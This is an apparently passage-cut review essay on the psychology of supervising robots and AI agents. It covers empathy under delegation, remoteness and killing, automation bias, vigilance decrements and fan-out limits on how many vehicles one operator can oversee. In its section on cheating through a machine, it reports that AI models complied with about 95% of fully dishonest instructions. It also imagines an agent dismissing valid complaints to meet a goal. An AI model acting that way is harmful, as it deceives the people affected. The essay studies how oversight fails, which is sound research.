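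The scans showed no difference between the three arrangements in the brain's response to the victim's pain. Only 23 people had usable scans, enough to detect a large effect reliably but not a modest one. The researchers also compared these scans with ones from an earlier experiment, in which other participants had pressed the button themselves. Some regions that scientists associate with empathy responded more strongly in the people who had acted directly. The paper's conclusion that giving orders dulls empathy relies on this comparison between different groups of people. The evidence is also weaker for commanders than for intermediaries, because in a second analysis, using a brain-wide pattern that tracks the sight of bodily pain, only intermediaries differed reliably from people who had chosen and acted for themselves.

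The EEG study had a less expected result. Caspar and colleagues measured the P3, a positive peak in brain activity that came 340 to 440 milliseconds after the tone, and so after any shock. The peak was larger when the victim received a shock than when they did not, by an average of 8.5 microvolts when a robot carried out the commander's order and 5.1 when a human did (*p* = 0.033 for the robot-human comparison, after correction for several comparisons). Participants also felt more responsible with the robot, at 86% against 76%. The paper reports a sample of 30 for this analysis, though its statistics imply 31.

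A third study, with 20 people in the final analysis, used a robot throughout. Commanders had a larger P3 response to the victim's pain (4.2 microvolts) than intermediaries (2.0 microvolts). The study compared painful shocks with harmless ones that also made the hand twitch, so the response can't have been only to the movement.

These results complicate the claim that machines always dull moral engagement. When another person presses the button, a commander can feel that the act is partly that person's. If a robot only presses the button, she has nobody to share the responsibility with and may pay more attention to the effects of her order. This fits Darley and Latané's theory, and a sole supervisor of machines might be more engaged than an officer with human subordinates.

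It would be rash to conclude much from this. The stronger response to the victim's pain did not reduce the number of shocks, since the victim received as many through the robot as through the human. The size of the P3 also did not predict how many shocks someone ordered. A stronger response later in the brain recording, which lasted longer than the P3, did predict fewer shocks, but this later response did not differ reliably between robot and human. In the scanner study, people felt about equally responsible with either executor.

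Another problem is that the researchers excluded people who almost always made the same choice, because they needed enough rounds with and without a shock to compare the two. Across the first two studies, they excluded 23 people from the brain analyses for ordering too few shocks. The evidence about how people respond to the victim's pain therefore largely leaves out the participants most willing to spare the victim.

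In the EEG study, 28 people gave usable time estimates, which did not differ between commanders and intermediaries or between human and robot executors. Commanders with longer estimates, and so a weaker sense of agency by this measure, ordered more shocks (*r* = 0.44), as did those who said they felt less responsible (*r* = −0.39). This gives the measure some credibility, although choosing to order shocks could instead have led people to distance themselves from them.

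Using time estimates to measure the sense of agency is unlikely to be useful outside the laboratory. The estimates stop reflecting differences in the sense of agency when the outcome comes more than about four seconds after the action. Caspar and colleagues therefore did not use them in the scanner, where the shock came several seconds after the key press. An AI agent's action may take effect hours after a supervisor approves it.

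### Someone else who could have acted

The robot in these studies only pressed a button on command. AI agents often choose what to do next, and a supervisor may see them as able to deal with a problem themselves. *Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017) examined how people feel about their own actions when someone else could have acted instead. Participants took actions with more or less unpleasant outcomes, sometimes alone and sometimes with a second player present. They had the same control over the outcome in both cases, and it was always obvious who had caused it, but they reported a weaker sense of agency when the other player was there. Their brains also responded less to news of the outcome, which Beyer and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants were monitoring the results less closely.

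In a later experiment, reported in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018) found that the other player's presence lowered felt agency by a similar amount however many points the participant had lost. If people were just making excuses, the drop should have appeared mainly when things went badly. The researchers think the weakening begins while a person is planning and carrying out the action. If so, a supervisor who feels less responsible when others are present isn't necessarily looking for someone to blame.

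A robot can have the same effect. In *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues had young adults play alongside Cozmo, a small toy-like robot. Participants gave up points to stop an inflating balloon before it burst. In half the rounds only they could stop it, and in the rest Cozmo could too. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo et al. (2020) then tested a passive air pump, and a robot and a human together. They think people feel less agency because they attribute intentions to the robot, so a device that seems to have no intentions should not reduce it.

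This could reconcile the experiments. Caspar's button-pressing robot was more like the air pump, and the commander had no one to share her decision with. An AI agent that explains its plan in full sentences and could have carried on without asking is probably more like Cozmo. The resemblance should be greatest when the supervisor is on the loop. However, none of these experiments used such an AI agent, so the comparison is conjecture.

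Silver and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency tends to grow when people cooperate closely and to shrink when they merely act in each other's presence. They also describe cooperative tasks with a clear hierarchy in which the dominant partner comes to feel agency over the subordinate's actions, the opposite of what happened to Caspar's commanders. A developer who spends an afternoon working through one problem with one agent might therefore feel more agency over the result than someone who approves requests from fifty agents.

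### Killing from another room

A supervisor not only acts through others but is also usually far from the people her decisions affect. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues at California State University, Northridge, tested the effect of distance separately. They gave each of 317 students ten ladybugs in clear capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. The students had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others ran it remotely and saw and heard it over a video link. Those in the same room killed fewer. The machine was fake and harmed no ladybugs.

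Telling some of the remote students that the machine was on the other side of the country did not significantly increase the number they killed. Rutchick's team concluded that feeling remote matters more than the number of miles. Moving a person to the next room may therefore cause most of the increase in killing, and a live picture with sound did not eliminate that increase in this experiment. Many supervisors of AI agents have much less information than that about what their agents are doing.

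According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), the students who killed more also reported fewer negative emotions about it. Killing may have reduced their discomfort, or those who minded less may have killed more. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) later added evidence in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* that distance itself reduces the discomfort.

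People misremember these feelings, which makes them harder to study. Choi, McManus and colleagues (2017), who include Rutchick, questioned people several weeks after a similar task. Participants remembered killing fewer insects than they had, and feeling more troubled than they had been. A supervisor who describes her work long afterwards may sincerely overstate both her restraint and her unease.

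Insects are a poor substitute for people. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, which adapts another bug-killing task, notes that killing a bug probably distresses a participant less than torturing a human being. But killing is irreversible, unlike a mild shock. The ladybug experiment also provides more evidence about distance than delegation, because every student operated the machine personally.

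### Cheating through a machine

The largest of these experiments involves AI directly, though it concerns dishonesty and not bodily harm. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed participants ten rolls of a die and paid them according to the numbers they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, and the researchers varied how they gave it instructions:

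- **Rules:** participants stated which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples:** participants trained the program by choosing one of three sets of sample reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or entirely dishonest.
- **Goals:** participants set a dial with seven notches that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In the first study, with 597 people, those assigned to use the program could not decline. In the second, with 801, people could decline, and about half did. The two studies had nearly the same results. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, about 75% when they wrote rules, about 50% when they chose examples and about 15% when they set the dial.

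Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating morally easier. Someone who writes rules for a program has to spell out the lie, such as reporting a six whenever the die shows a three, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. People often direct AI agents by setting goals. If a manager tells an agent to clear a backlog of complaints by Friday, the agent may dismiss valid ones without being told to.

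Only one of the seven notches on the dial counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. Some participants may also have picked a middle setting because it looked reasonable, without thinking of it as cheating. It would therefore be wrong to infer that 85% of people will deliberately cheat when a machine gives them the chance. The interface probably did matter, though, because the researchers found the same pattern when they relabelled the ends of the dial and when they analysed the reported numbers.

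Further experiments separated the effect of vague instructions from the effect of delegating to a machine. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a second version, people reported earnings that were subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%. The difference was real but small, so delegating to a machine seems in itself to have encouraged dishonesty much less than the dial did.

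Human executors carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Those models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and the rates may not hold for current ones. The human figures will stay relevant for longer, and they show how much a commander is helped by subordinates who may refuse, since the human executors stopped more than half of the worst instructions.

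Other research on delegation is mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people became more cooperative when artificial agents acted for them in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The same paper cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as with a human, and another in which people choosing someone to share out money for them tended to pick whoever gave away least. Delegation can therefore make people behave better or worse, depending largely on what they have to say to the delegate and whether they can pick one that will do what they would rather not do themselves.

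### One executor at a time

Participants in these experiments mostly decided for themselves what to do, whereas a supervisor often approves or rejects a machine's proposal, sometimes with a restricted set of options, as in the drone task of *Don't blame me* (2026). Participants also had far more contact with the results. Caspar's commanders saw or heard the effect of each order within seconds, while a person overseeing fifty agents may never learn the outcomes of most actions she approved.

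The main limitation of these experiments is the small number of agents. A commander who ordered shocks in 60 rounds gave every order to the same person or robot. Beyer's participants had one other player, and those in the balloon task had one or two. These experiments can show what changes when someone hands over an act, but not what changes when the number of agents rises from one to fifty.

Their results fit two accounts. A person may lose some of her sense of authorship only when the first agent takes over, or she may lose a little more with each agent she adds, because she sees less of each act and of the people it affects. Researchers could distinguish between these accounts by giving commanders one, five or twenty executors while keeping the number of decisions, the pay and the time for each decision the same, which none of these experiments did.

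## Experiments on approving or rejecting a machine's recommendation

A supervisor of agents spends most of her time responding to their proposals. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond when a machine disagrees with them about a life-and-death decision. Participants took charge of a simulated military drone and decided at each stop whether to fire a missile, with a robot advising them. Beforehand, they saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The researchers ran the experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online.

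The drone visited 12 places. At each one, eight grey aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and then the participant chose whether to fire. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and had told participants that the final decision was theirs. It actually agreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right, and did not analyse the photographs. Participants never found out whether their answers were correct.

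| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online participants did worse than chance. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projected one. People changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that gave its opinion in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid.

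### Taking it seriously and still giving way

Participants reported taking the task seriously even though nobody could die, and their choices support this. They were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, as one would expect of people reluctant to kill even in a simulation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back.

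Caring about the outcome can also be a reason to defer. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot, judging independently, is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and she should expect it to be the robot in

0.8 × 0.28 / (0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72) = 61% of cases.

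If she wants to spare civilians, she should follow the robot. Her mistake is believing, without having seen any evidence, that the robot is good at the task.

Two features of the task made deference more likely than it would be in many real jobs. The photograph that stayed on the screen gave no clue to who was in the building, so participants could rely only on their memory of a symbol. They also had no safe way to refuse, because the researchers had told them that any enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians. Rejecting an agent's request usually causes only a delay.

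More troubling, people in the laboratory who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident after switching. They rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 before the robot disagreed and 48 after they switched, while people who kept their own answer had started at 66. Those who switched acted on the robot's opinion without becoming convinced of it. A supervisor who does this can give no reason for her decision except that the machine recommended it.

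### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where people follow bad advice, and omission errors, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Two possible causes they mention are mental laziness and "moral buffering", in which people rely on a machine partly because it will spare them some guilt if things go wrong.

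The term covers three different failures. A supervisor may not notice that a proposal is mistaken, or she may see or suspect the mistake and defer anyway. She may also approve or reject without feeling that the decision is hers, even when she gets the answer right. Holbrook's experiments measured deference. Participants recorded their own judgement first, and when the robot disagreed, they gave it up most of the time. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's advice, but committing to an answer first usually did not stop these participants from deferring.

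In experiments funded by the Australian Army, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no sign of automation bias. Officer cadets played a gunner in a shelter, protecting colleagues 500 metres away. In each 20-second clip, a stranger appeared and produced either a gun or a harmless object, and the cadet could shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and half the labels were wrong. The first 54 cadets seemed to ignore the labels. The researchers thought the clips might be too easy, so they darkened and blurred them and tested another 27 cadets.

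The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. With clear clips, the cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time when the label was right and 75.9% when it was wrong. With blurred clips, they did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2%) than with right ones (69.4%).

The paper concludes that some of the ethical worry about such software is premature, but the study is too small to be very reassuring. For one type of blurred clip, the statistical model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

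A more alarming result had little to do with the software. In the clear clips, a cadet facing someone in military clothing had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle, but only a 32% chance if the person held an unusually shaped camera, one of the harmless objects. By that estimate, about two in three cadets would have shot someone for holding a camera, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the cadets as hesitant to shoot. They were also overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. These cadets misidentified the object themselves rather than deferring to the software, and they were too confident for a correct label to help.

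People seem to defer to a machine when they have little evidence of their own and its errors are hidden. Holbrook's participants followed a robot's worthless advice when they had only a faint memory to rely on and no way to detect the robot's mistakes. The cadets ignored their software's labels, although these were no worse than the robot's advice. They could watch the scene for themselves and catch the software's mistakes, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first error they noticed.

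A supervisor of many agents is usually in this position. Each agent she adds is likely to leave her with less first-hand knowledge to weigh against its recommendation. If so, supervising more agents should make her defer more even if she trusts each one no more than before, though neither study tested this.

### Knowing that the advice is unfair

Identifying a forgotten symbol or a blurred gun requires little moral judgement. Hiring and lending require more, because a recommendation can be accurate and still treat someone unjustly. The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight partly to prevent such discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment on whether oversight does prevent it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with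 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The applicants were real people, drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier added up as many sums as they could in five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train several prediction models. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models left both out. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, either alone, with a fair model's advice or with a generic model's advice. They earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed, and that applicant was paid too.

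The researchers told people using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the others that the fair model would keep them from discriminating on gender or nationality. These messages made no difference to how closely people followed the advice. If people had overridden the advice out of concern for fairness, they should have overridden the generic model more often.

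Overall, though, participants followed neither model closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

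Weak influence still did harm. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model, which also disadvantaged Italian applicants. In the Commission's own summaries of this result, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true, because someone who follows a biased adviser only occasionally will still drift towards its bias, and she may sincerely believe that she is using her own judgement.

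The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with a model's advice as without it. The advice therefore added a bias to the ones they already had rather than replacing their judgement, and oversight let them override the fair model in favour of the kind of applicant they liked.

Interviews with 13 participants suggest why the warning had so little effect. They saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Their deference to the employer resembles Bandura's displacement of responsibility, with the employer rather than the machine as the authority. A supervisor who clearly sees what an agent is doing wrong may still approve it if she thinks her employer would want her to. With only 13 volunteers, the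 interviews can't establish how common this is.

### Looking without seeing

Many supervisors receive work that a machine has already checked, as with Claude Code's automated screening or factory lines where a robot inspects parts before a person does. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people look less carefully when a machine has checked first. In their experiment, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad soldering. Half the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm named Panda had already inspected each board, and they saw red marks around the defects it had found.

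Panda marked the first 240 pictures without error but missed five defects in the last 80. Students in the robot group found an average of 3.30 of those five, missing about a third, while students working alone found 4.23, missing about 15%.

The students who worked with Panda appeared to search as diligently as the other group. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each student had looked. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, and their time per picture fell from about 19 seconds at the start to about 11 seconds by the end. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the robot group kept searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this to airline pilots who look at a display and still fail to notice that the aircraft is in the wrong mode.

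This is a problem for anyone who uses activity logs to check whether a supervisor is doing her job. A log might show how long she took and whether she opened every file and scrolled to the end. The two groups in this experiment were indistinguishable by those measures. They differed only on the defects that Panda missed, which served as a seeded test.

The students' own reports did not reveal the difference in attention either. Both groups said that they had worked hard, had done a very good job and felt responsible for the task, with no significant difference between them. Apparently, people can feel responsible for a task and still do it less attentively because a machine has already worked on it. This is a reason to doubt that making supervisors feel more responsible would be enough to make them catch more errors.

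The evidence is limited. The comparison relies on five defects per student, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, since a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Students in the robot group all saw the same long run of perfect work before the mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether a less reliable robot would have kept them more alert. But the direction of the result is consistent with earlier work that Cymek and colleagues cite, in which people who checked chemical products after a nearly faultless human colleague did fewer checks over time and missed more defects.

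The robot also increased the number of defects found, even though the students working with it were less attentive. It found 91 of the 96 defects, so if the students left its correct marks in place, each student and robot together found about 94, or 98%. Students working alone found about 80% across the whole experiment.

This trade-off looks worse when the remaining errors are moral. An automated check on an agent's actions may be good at blocking dangerous commands but poor at detecting that an email reveals something told in confidence. If the check makes the supervisor less attentive overall, she will miss more of the cases that only she could have caught.

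### One option left

The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* measured whether people feel that a decision is their own. The researchers recruited 274 people online, and each watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind, a failing battery or trees ahead. When the video ended, six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could choose from all six. For the other groups, a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one.

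*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same participants, describes how the researchers set up the choices. In the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever participants did. They then rated how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

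People who were left with only one selectable action by the AI felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash, and felt less able to understand or foresee it, although everyone had watched the same videos. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions to choose from.

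The single-option group felt less responsible but did not clearly shift that responsibility to the developer or the system. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between groups, and ratings of the system's responsibility differed only between the groups with one option and six. *Don't blame me* takes the fairly high ratings for the AI as a sign that people treated it as a moral agent. That may read too much into the ratings, since people also say that a faulty brake was responsible for an accident without meaning that it deserves blame.

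The single-option group was the only one with significantly better overall accuracy, because the one button they could press was always the right one. A script that always pressed it would have scored 100% on the nine videos that counted. A separate round-by-round analysis by Faas and colleagues suggests that milder restrictions can help too, since in the first round people with six options were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two. If that holds up, removing bad options can improve decisions while people still feel the decision is theirs.

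The tenth video complicates this hopeful reading. Nobody could have saved that drone, so people with six options had no more real control over the crash than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. Felt responsibility seems to depend on whether people appear to have a choice, not on whether any of their choices would have helped. *Don't blame me* warns designers against offering "pseudo-choices" that leave people without real control. Its results imply that pseudo-choices could be quite effective at making people feel responsible for harm they can't prevent, and so make them more willing moral crumple zones.

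Participants rejected all the actions in less than 2% of decisions by either of the paper's two counts. The results section lists 22 rejections in the group with one option, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six, which adds up to 50. The discussion section gives 44 out of 2,800 decisions. But 274 people making ten decisions each would make 2,740, so the 2,800 probably includes decisions by six people whom the researchers had excluded.

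Rejecting every action could not save the drone, so a sensible participant had no reason to do it, and this low figure does not show that people were unwilling to refuse. The single-option group otherwise resembles a supervisor who answers permission prompts, because she too can only accept or reject the one action an agent proposes. But her refusal normally prevents the action, so she has a real alternative and may feel more responsible than a participant whose only useful option was to approve. The experiment had no condition in which refusal worked, though that condition would have been the most useful for understanding how people approve agents' actions.

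Faas and colleagues also found that the effects of restriction grew with time. After the first video, the groups felt about equally free to make their own decisions and found the work about equally meaningful. Later, the single-option group rated both lower than the other groups did. By the ninth video, the single-option group decided in an estimated 2.9 seconds, while the others took about 3.5. They had less to decide, so their speed alone doesn't show carelessness. But the gap in how meaningful the work felt opened within ten decisions, and it might grow much wider in a job made up of hundreds of approvals.

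### Stakes, expertise and queues

Each of these studies measured only part of what a supervisor can get wrong.

| Study | Participants | Consequences for others | Failure measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 students and online volunteers | Simulated | Deferring |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | Simulated | Deferring to labels, misjudging the scene |
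| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals | Small real payments | Deferring to advice known to be unfair |
| Cymek and colleagues | 42 students | None | Not seeing the error |
| *Don't blame me* | 274 online volunteers | Simulated | Not feeling that the decision is one's own |

Cymek and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt, but with only a single question at the end. None of the studies followed the same people through all three failures, so they can't establish whether people who feel that a decision is theirs are also more willing to overrule a machine.

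Only the hiring and lending experiment had real consequences for anyone else, and those amounted to a few euros. It is unclear how higher stakes would affect people's decisions. A supervisor who could kill someone might think more carefully, or she might stick to the machine's recommendation because she could not bear to be wrong alone. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues raise the second possibility and recommend testing it with graver scenarios.

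Expertise may also matter. The professionals and the cadets, who knew something about the kind of decision they faced, mostly made their own decisions, while Holbrook's students and online volunteers, who had never seen the task before, deferred to the machine. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in many other ways. Deciding independently also did not make the experienced groups reliable. The professionals were no better at resisting unfair advice than fair advice, and many of the cadets fired at a camera.

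Unlike the 1,053 people in a test with a dangerous command, none of these participants supervised a working AI agent. They handled one recommendation at a time, from one machine. Most made only ten or twelve decisions, and nobody had to leave a case unfinished because another was waiting. Participants who deferred did so because they trusted the machine or doubted themselves. A supervisor with forty agents may trust none of them and still approve their requests, because checking one request properly would mean neglecting the other thirty-nine agents.

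## Trials with one operator and many vehicles

For more than twenty years, engineers have studied how many unmanned vehicles one person can handle. In their trials, unlike the experiments on machine advice, the operator must divide attention among several machines. The research includes a formula for the number of vehicles one person can supervise, measurements of how far operators fall short of that number, and a field exercise in which one commander directed about a hundred robots.

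### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich introduced it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, along with neglect time (*NT*), their measure of a robot's autonomy. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator then needs to bring performance back up.

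Suppose an operator has just finished with one robot. It will now run by itself for the neglect time, during which she can attend to *NT* / *IT* other robots before the first one needs her again. Counting the first robot as well,

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1.

In the arithmetic of attention, each agent needed a one-minute review every ten minutes. Interaction time is therefore one minute and neglect time is nine, so fan-out is 9 / 1 + 1 = 10, which matches the number of agents that exactly filled the reviewer's hour.

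Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first gave a simulated robot a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck, but the resulting neglect times were much too long. In videos of people at work, operators redirected robots early when they saw a dead end coming, and gave short, easy goals to robots they didn't trust. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. Activity time divided by interaction time gives the number of robots one person can keep active. By this measure, a person can drive only one car, because a car needs steering almost whenever it is moving. A factory robot, by contrast, may run for months after a day of setup.

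Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more to check before deciding which one needs attention next. Adding the 15 seconds of reorientation from the earlier example lengthens each one-minute review to 75 seconds and reduces fan-out from ten to about eight.

### Waiting and lost awareness

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting (*WT*), which has the same effect as a longer interaction:

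fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

If each of the agents above waits two minutes for attention, fan-out drops from ten to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many agents a person can manage, not a prediction. They also cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that threshold would limit the operator to seven of the ten agents, even if none had to wait.

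Vehicles wait in a queue while the operator is busy with another vehicle, but they also wait when she hasn't noticed that they need attention. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people, nine of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Waiting due to the operator's lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in queues.

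The researchers counted awareness as lost only if a drone needed help while the operator was doing nothing else. For example, operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a dangerous area without trying to redirect it. Yet lost awareness made up a larger share of the delay in the busier sessions (72%, compared with 63% in the quieter ones). A supervisor with a heavy workload may therefore miss things even when she has time to deal with them.

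Cummings and Mitchell also compared four versions of the software, but only three people used each, so the comparison is rough. The simplest version presented the schedule as a table of text. Another recommended schedule changes to avoid busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% for this version and by up to 67% for the others. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment can't show directly what happens as the number rises.

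In the most automated version, users supervised a weapon as humans on the loop and were responsible for deciding whether each firing was appropriate. The researchers measured how long drones waited, but did not include an unlawful target to test whether users would veto the strike, although the software already had a veto button.

### Controlling and supervising

How many vehicles a person can handle depends on how much of the work automation does. Cummings and her colleagues divide that work into keeping the aircraft stable, navigating, and managing the mission and the payload, which may be a camera or a weapon. They estimate that one person can control four or five vehicles if automation handles stability and navigation, and can supervise up to 12, according to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016).

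The gap was wider in Porat and colleagues' own studies of highly experienced military operators, who could supervise up to 15 drones but control only three. Supervising meant monitoring the health of the aircraft, while controlling meant managing the mission and the payload. At the start of the project, a supervising operator compared 13 readings for each drone with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone. Better displays and automation made this much faster.

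The higher number therefore applies to the task with less moral content. An operator can't learn from engine readings who is in front of the camera, and someone with 15 aircraft in good working order may not know what any of their cameras is showing. Teams also generally did better than one person with the same number of drones, except where the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped.

Automation can increase while the human stays in the loop. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators performed better when the software waited for their consent than when it acted unless they objected. The experiment tested both arrangements on finding targets, however, so it doesn't show which one leads to more careful moral decisions.

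### Acceptable performance

Every fan-out figure depends on what counts as acceptable performance, because that determines how long a robot can be left alone. A survey drone that needs a one-minute check of its battery and route after 19 minutes of flying by itself would have a fan-out of 19 / 1 + 1 = 20. If the operator also had to check whether people had moved into its path, and could leave it for only two minutes between checks, fan-out would fall to 2 / 1 + 1 = 3, even with the same drone and operator. A trial that leaves bystanders out of its standard of performance may therefore greatly overestimate how many drones a person can oversee responsibly.

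In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and the volunteer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, volunteers did worse than when it stayed the same size.

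After the swarm shrank slightly, volunteers often reported more effort than was normal for that swarm size, as if they were still recovering from the larger swarm. If this holds for longer jobs, taking two agents away from an overworked supervisor may not bring immediate relief.

The task tests whether people can keep track of many moving things, which a supervisor would need to do to notice a harm. But a missing blue dot harms nobody, and the volunteers have nothing to weigh or refuse. Researchers could adapt the design by having a civilian walk under one of the drones and asking volunteers whether to stop that drone. This would begin to show how the number of drones affects whether people notice moral problems.

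### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried much larger numbers of vehicles in a programme called OFFSET. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how one team fared in the final exercise, at an urban training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

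The commander stood in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual reality headset that displayed a three-dimensional model of the streets. The commander chose from preset tactics, which other researchers call "plays", instead of steering individual robots. To have a building surveyed, for example, the commander selected it, and software chose nearby vehicles with the right cameras, which planned their own routes. The team also wrote mission plans beforehand that combined many tactics, and the commander released them in phases to gather information, find a target and secure it. On the day DARPA's guests came to watch, the commander launched a plan with eight tactics, each for several vehicles, within seconds.

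The figure of 100 robots includes simulated vehicles. In the main shifts with one commander, between 81 and 93 of the more than 100 vehicles were real. The largest deployment used 110 vehicles, some of them simulated, but two commanders each took half of the area.

Those two were also the only commanders in the study. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. They show what well-practised experts can do, which may be far more than an ordinary officer could.

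The commander did not work alone either. Other people changed batteries and watched for safety hazards, and a team member told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a swarm built for the same programme, lists five human roles, including a swarm commander who set the objectives but did not directly command the swarm. A person who supervises a hundred robots may still be one of Thompson's "many hands", the many people who contribute to an outcome.

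### Measuring overload

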